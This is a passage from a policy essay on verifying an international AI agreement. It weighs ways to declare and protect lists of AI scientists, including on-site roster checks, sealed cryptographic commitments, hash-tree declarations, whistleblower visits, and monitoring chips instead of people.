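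Inspectors could recover some of this by asking for names at the site. The state would declare only roles in advance. Once there, the inspectors would ask for the staff roster for a particular role and choose people from it to interview. If the state had declared 34 training engineers and only 31 were present, the inspectors could ask who the other three were and where they had gone. Chemical weapons inspectors may already examine any records they consider relevant and interview any staff, so this would be much closer to existing practice than a central list of names.

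A thief who broke into the inspectorate would then find at most the names that inspectors had brought back. But if inspectors interviewed 20 of the 150 staff each year, chosen at random, and nobody changed jobs, they would meet about three-quarters of the staff within ten years. Unless they left their notes at the site, the inspectorate would gradually build the list that the agreement was supposed to avoid.

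The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the OPCW to keep a sealed container at an inspected site for photographs, plans and other information that inspectors may need on a later visit. An AI inspectorate could leave old rosters in such a container and compare them with the current roster each time it returned. It could then see who had left without keeping a list at its headquarters.

The inspectors would still remember some of the names, which matters more if they work for a rival government. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Under an agreement between only the United States and China, names revealed at a site would therefore probably go straight to the other side's officials. International inspectors would pose a different risk, because they could easily leave for a company that wanted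 to hire the people they had just interviewed. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million.

Naming scientists on request does not prevent their own government from coercing them, since the request tells officials whom the inspectors want to see. The inspectors could reduce suspicion by drawing names from the roster at random in front of the government's representatives, so that being chosen would not suggest a scientist had already talked. But inspectors with a tip about a particular scientist could not rely on a random draw to select that person.

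The method also works only at sites that inspectors can visit. Staff at a secret laboratory appear on no declared roster, so the best clue may be that someone has disappeared from a declared one. Inspectors could then ask the state where that person works now and request an interview. Over time, this would give them far fewer names than a full declaration, but most would belong to experts who had recently left a declared laboratory, including some of the people a recruiter or assassin would most like to find.

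## Keeping a list confidential: restricted access, sealed lists and cryptography

Inspectors who ask for names only during site visits still leave with some, and an inspectorate that receives a full declaration of names may hold thousands. The simplest protection is to limit who can read the file. A state can also hand over a sealed list, whose entries nobody else can read until the state opens them one at a time. Both methods reduce *L*, the chance that the list reaches an attacker, but they don't stop a government from threatening its own scientists or leaving some of them off the list.

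### Rules about who can read the list

With a reading room, the list stays in the declaring state and inspectors go there to consult it, as the IAEA can do with sensitive facility designs. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lets such documents stay with the state only if they remain available for "ready further examination". A state could still close the room in a crisis, when inspectors would most want to see the list. It could also watch which pages they read, or edit the list between visits.

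An inspectorate that keeps its own copy of the list can restrict access by job. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* to the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every post in the secretariat to have a formal description specifying the confidential information its holder may see. But internal rules are of little use if the agreement requires the inspectorate to share the list with others. Under Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Both governments would therefore get the names, even if few of the body's own staff had access to them.

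Split custody means that several people must act together to read the list. The inspectorate can encrypt it and divide the key among five custodians in different countries, so that opening the file takes any three of them. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing any one custodian's share, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three shares in a year is about 0.12 percent. The thefts may not be independent, because one software flaw could expose all five custodians. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the readable copy that appears on someone's screen each time three custodians open the file for an inspector.

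The inspectorate could also use numbers in place of names. Its file might show that number 0417 was an algorithm researcher in 2027 and left in 2028, while the key linking numbers to names stayed in a reading room. Similarly, the OPCW must store information, as far as its work allows, in a form that does not directly identify the facility concerned. If each scientist had a permanent number, inspectors would see when one left and was replaced, which a declaration listing only roles would hide. But the state could give a departed scientist's number to someone else, so inspectors would need a way to check that it still belonged to the same person.

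Deletion dates limit how many people a leak can expose. Suppose a list starts with 5,000 people, and each year 1,000 leave and 1,000 newcomers replace them. After ten annual lists, an inspectorate that kept every name would hold 14,000. If it deleted people two years after they left, it would hold about 7,000. But deleting old names also removes evidence. Inspectors in Iraq found the gaps in the government's list by comparing it with files from the 1990s.

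### Sealing an entry

A cryptographic commitment lets a state fix the content of an entry now and reveal it later. Cryptographers formalised the technique in the 1980s, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which applies it to a system for tracking warheads. For a list of people, it would work like this:

1. The state writes down a person's name and role, such as "Anna Example, training engineer".
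2. It generates a long random number, different for every entry, and adds it to the text.
3. It puts the whole text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, often 256 bits.
4. It gives the inspectors the code and keeps the name, role and random number.
5. If the inspectors challenge the entry, the state hands over all three. They run the same function, and a matching code shows that the state has not changed the entry.

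A good hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the code does not reveal the entry. Finding two texts with the same code is also practically impossible, so the state cannot commit to one scientist and later claim that it meant another. With a 256-bit code, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits.

The random number is necessary because names are easy to guess. Without it, an attacker who stole the codes could compute the code for each of a million known engineers and look for matches, which would take an ordinary computer a few seconds. Trying each name with 12 possible roles would not take much longer. For the 2,708 people credited on six leading AI models, trying every combination of name and role would take only about 32,000 guesses.

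If the entry includes a 256-bit random number, the attacker would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each name. A billion computers making a billion guesses a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A birth date would be a poor substitute, since there are only about 20,000 likely dates for a working adult.

The state needs the random numbers to open its entries. If it lost them in a fire, or claimed to, the inspectors would be left with useless codes. Iraq's missing records of destroyed weapons caused a similar problem. An agreement could treat lost random numbers as a violation, or require the state to leave an encrypted copy with custodians abroad. The state's own readable list could still be stolen, as Iran's archive was.

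### A declaration opened in stages

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed sealing a whole declaration of weapons sites and opening it gradually as negotiations progressed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had suggested something similar for warheads, and noted that most states were still reluctant to declare their inventories.

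The proposal joins the codes for separate entries into a hash tree. A computer hashes the codes in pairs to produce new ones, then repeats this until one is left. That top code commits the state to the entire list and is short enough for a diplomat to carry on a piece of paper. A list of 150 scientists would fit into a tree with 256 places. To open one entry, the state would disclose its contents and eight other codes from the tree. Together, these are enough to recompute the top code but reveal nothing about the other 149 people. The 106 empty places would contain sealed blanks, so outsiders could not tell how many people the state had declared.

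Philippe and colleagues also wanted inspectors to be able to ask about a site the state had not shown them. They laid a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over North Korea and gave each point its own place in the tree. Experts expected only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the places would be empty. If the United States suspected a location, it would give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that place in the tree. If a site was listed there, the two sides would plan a later inspection. If the place was empty, inspectors would have to visit the location to check that nothing forbidden was going on.

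Other features would suit a list of people. An entry can have layers, so a state could reveal a scientist's name and role first and keep the workplace sealed until an interview. Each entry includes a random number supplied by an outsider, which proves that the state did not prepare the code long in advance. If every new declaration includes a signed code from the previous one, the state cannot rewrite its earlier declarations. Inspectors could then follow the numbered identities described above and catch a state that reassigned one.

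A grid of places has no exact equivalent for people. A state could give every national identity number a place in the tree, and 31 levels would be enough for everyone in China. But inspectors often know a person's name and not the identity number. They would have to ask the state for it, and a dishonest government could supply the number of someone else with the same name.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Philippe and colleagues mention SHA-1, a once common function for which researchers produced two different documents with the same code. They suggest combining several functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them is secure, and making new codes when doubts arise about a function. New codes would prevent future cheating, but they could not protect a secret if an attacker had kept the old ones and learned to reverse them.

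### North Korea's "target list"

Philippe and colleagues presented their method as a way out of a deadlock. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons, but they wrote that North Korea "does not want to provide a target list" that could enable a preventive attack. Kile gives a similar account in *North Korean–United States nuclear diplomacy*, in the 2020 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Citing a July 2018 *Newsweek* article, Kile writes that Kim Jong Un repeatedly refused to disclose the sites without a permanent peace treaty, because that would amount to giving an enemy a list of targets.

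The fear that the list would reveal targets was plausible, but Kim was also bargaining. When US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked for the list in October 2018, Kim refused and demanded a declaration ending the Korean War instead (Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list*). A sealed list would have addressed the fear but not met that demand.

By early 2019 the US envoy had said that North Korea could provide its declaration "at some point" in the process, rather than at the start. The Hanoi summit that February broke down mainly over sanctions, not the deadlock over the list, according to Kile, and the negotiations made no progress for the rest of the year. The talks therefore did not test whether a government that fears an attack would trust a sealed list.

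The North Korean list was also about places. A missile base is hard to move, so inspectors can still visit it if the state opens its list entry late. A scientist can leave the country, die or change jobs before the state opens the entry, so inspectors may find that they asked too late.

### Finding people who are missing

Lies in a sealed list can go unnoticed for years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggested using sealed declarations to phase in an AI agreement, with a delay before opening that shrinks as trust grows. It warned that the contents could be false unless inspectors open some entries, chosen at random or because they look suspicious.

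Opening entries at random works well for detecting invented ones. If ten of 150 entries name people who do not do the stated work, opening 20 at random has about a 77 percent chance of including at least one of them. But it cannot find people who were never on the list, so inspectors need names from another source for that.

Suppose a state has 160 relevant staff and declares 150. Inspectors independently know 20 of the 160, chosen at random, and ask to see their entries. The chance that at least one of the 20 is missing from the list is

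1 − C(150, 20) / C(160, 20) ≈ 0.75

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all 20 come from the 150 declared staff. Inspectors who knew only ten people would have a 49 percent chance of catching an omission, and those who knew 40 would have a 95 percent chance.

The real figure would probably be lower than 75 percent, because the state would hide the people inspectors are least likely to know, such as those who have never published, spoken at a conference or worked abroad. If inspectors were only a quarter as likely to know a hidden person as the calculation assumes, their chance of catching an omission would fall to about 27 percent, and to zero if they knew none of the ten.

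The state also learns from each challenge whom the inspectors know. If they ask about a technician whose name has never appeared outside the laboratory, officials will start looking for whoever gave them the name. The state can also use the 20 names to cheat more safely next time by choosing its hidden staff from the other 140, so that asking about the same 20 people again would catch nobody. If the inspectors asked about only five people a year, they would reveal less, but their chance of catching an omission would drop to 28 percent.

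Inspectors could hide the names they care about among many others taken from conference programmes. They could also use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method in which parties jointly calculate a result without showing each other their data. The inspectors would enter their 20 names, the state would enter its list, and both would learn only how many of the 20 were missing. The state would also have to prove that it had entered the same list it had sealed. The computation would protect the inspectors' sources until they found an omission, but to investigate it they would have to name the people they were asking about.

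A missing name doesn't prove cheating, because inspectors' information can be out of date. If two of their 20 names belonged to people who had left the laboratory, the inspectors would find those two missing, plus about one real omission on average. They would have to investigate all three, and the state would have a believable excuse for each.

Even perfect challenges could test only the names that inspectors already had. Harack and colleagues explain that completeness is hard to prove because a state can give a convincing account of what a known team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. They also discuss a more intrusive option, using AI to monitor key staff continuously, but a system with that much access would be a very valuable target for spies and hackers. The state would still have to prove that it was monitoring the right people.

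### Visits to a neutral site

Scientists may know about colleagues or projects missing from a declaration, but they need a safe way to report them. Encryption does not help them if their own government is the danger, as it was in Iraq. Harack and colleagues describe a whistleblowing scheme in which everyone in a chosen group would regularly travel to a neutral building, where they could report violations in private. Because everyone would go, a visit would not mark anyone as an informant.

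Baker and colleagues add that all visits should be the same length, so that guards outside cannot tell who had more to say. A very large company could not send everyone. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. A laboratory with 150 covered staff could send each of them four times a year by sending about 12 a week.

The state might send actors or leave out people it finds inconvenient. Baker and colleagues propose checking visitors against publications and social media, and testing them on the knowledge their jobs require. They also describe a computer on which an employee could read the employer's declarations while representatives of the state and the inspectorate were in the room but unable to see the screen. Inspectors could check a personnel declaration the same way, by showing engineers the entries for their own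 team and asking whether anyone was missing.

Harack and colleagues would even limit each visitor to a single yes-or-no answer. A computer would add up the answers and give both sides only the total. This would prevent visitors from revealing unrelated secrets, and no individual answer would leave the building.

A small total is hard to interpret. If 100 people answer and each has a 1 percent chance of pressing the wrong button, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring four positive answers before anyone investigates would cut that chance to about 2 percent, but then a violation that only three honest people knew about would go unnoticed. A total of one could also endanger the person who gave the positive answer if only five people in the group could have known anything.

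Harack and colleagues see more basic weaknesses. The state can keep the secret work away from everyone who makes the visits, or choose people whose loyalty it trusts. It can threaten the scientists or their relatives beforehand. It might also persuade them that it will find out who talked, or punish the whole group if anyone talks. Such a threat works even if the system is perfectly anonymous, as long as the scientists believe it.

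To rule out threats, inspectors would need to know a great deal about the scientists' lives and contacts. Harack and colleagues note that a state may consider even the location of someone's home or workplace a national security matter. If inspectors collected those details to protect scientists from their own government, they would be compiling the information a foreign assassin would most want to steal. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which requires much less surveillance but helps only those who can leave the country.

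Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower schemes can be useful in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for regulating militaries or secret government projects. They take a similar view of interviews, and doubt that states would ever accept a robust interview system when the stakes were high. If they are right, these methods would work best where violations are least likely to be hidden.

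### Monitoring chips instead of people

Harack and colleagues would put more effort into monitoring computing hardware than people. They think it is extremely difficult to account for everyone who might have relevant knowledge, but comparatively easy to account for the most advanced AI chips. The supply of chips is limited, so the more chips inspectors account for, the fewer a secret project can have, unless the state also makes chips secretly. Expertise is not limited in the same way, because a government can train more people.

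Hardware is also safer to declare than people. A stolen register of chips could help an enemy choose which data centres to bomb, endangering the people who work there, but it would not identify anyone. Harack and colleagues also describe equipment that would let inspectors monitor chips closely without learning exactly where they were, which an interviewer cannot do with a scientist.

The main drawback is time. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. Until then, inspectors would have to rely more on people.

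Scher and colleagues give a longer-term reason for not relying on hardware alone. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable AI has fallen by a factor of three each year as algorithms have improved. Their draft allows groups of up to 16 advanced chips to run without monitoring. If that rate continued, inspectors would have to lower the limit to fewer than two chips after two years and to less than one after three to keep the same level of assurance. A single invention can also cut the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

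This is a strong argument for restricting some research, but a weaker one for listing researchers. A small team working on algorithms with ordinary computers would be hard to find by counting chips and almost as hard to find with a personnel list, since a state that wanted to hide the team would leave its members off. The list could still provide a clue if some of them had previously worked at a declared laboratory.

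Using both methods should catch more cheating than either would alone. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 percent. But a project with five people and a few dozen chips could evade both checks because it is small, and then the chance of evading both could be close to 5 percent.

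Automation will probably make inspectors rely even more on hardware checks. Baker and colleagues expect checks that depend on staff to become less effective as AI takes over engineering work, because a secret project will need fewer people who might talk. The AI systems that replace those people will need chips, so inspectors will have another reason to count chips.
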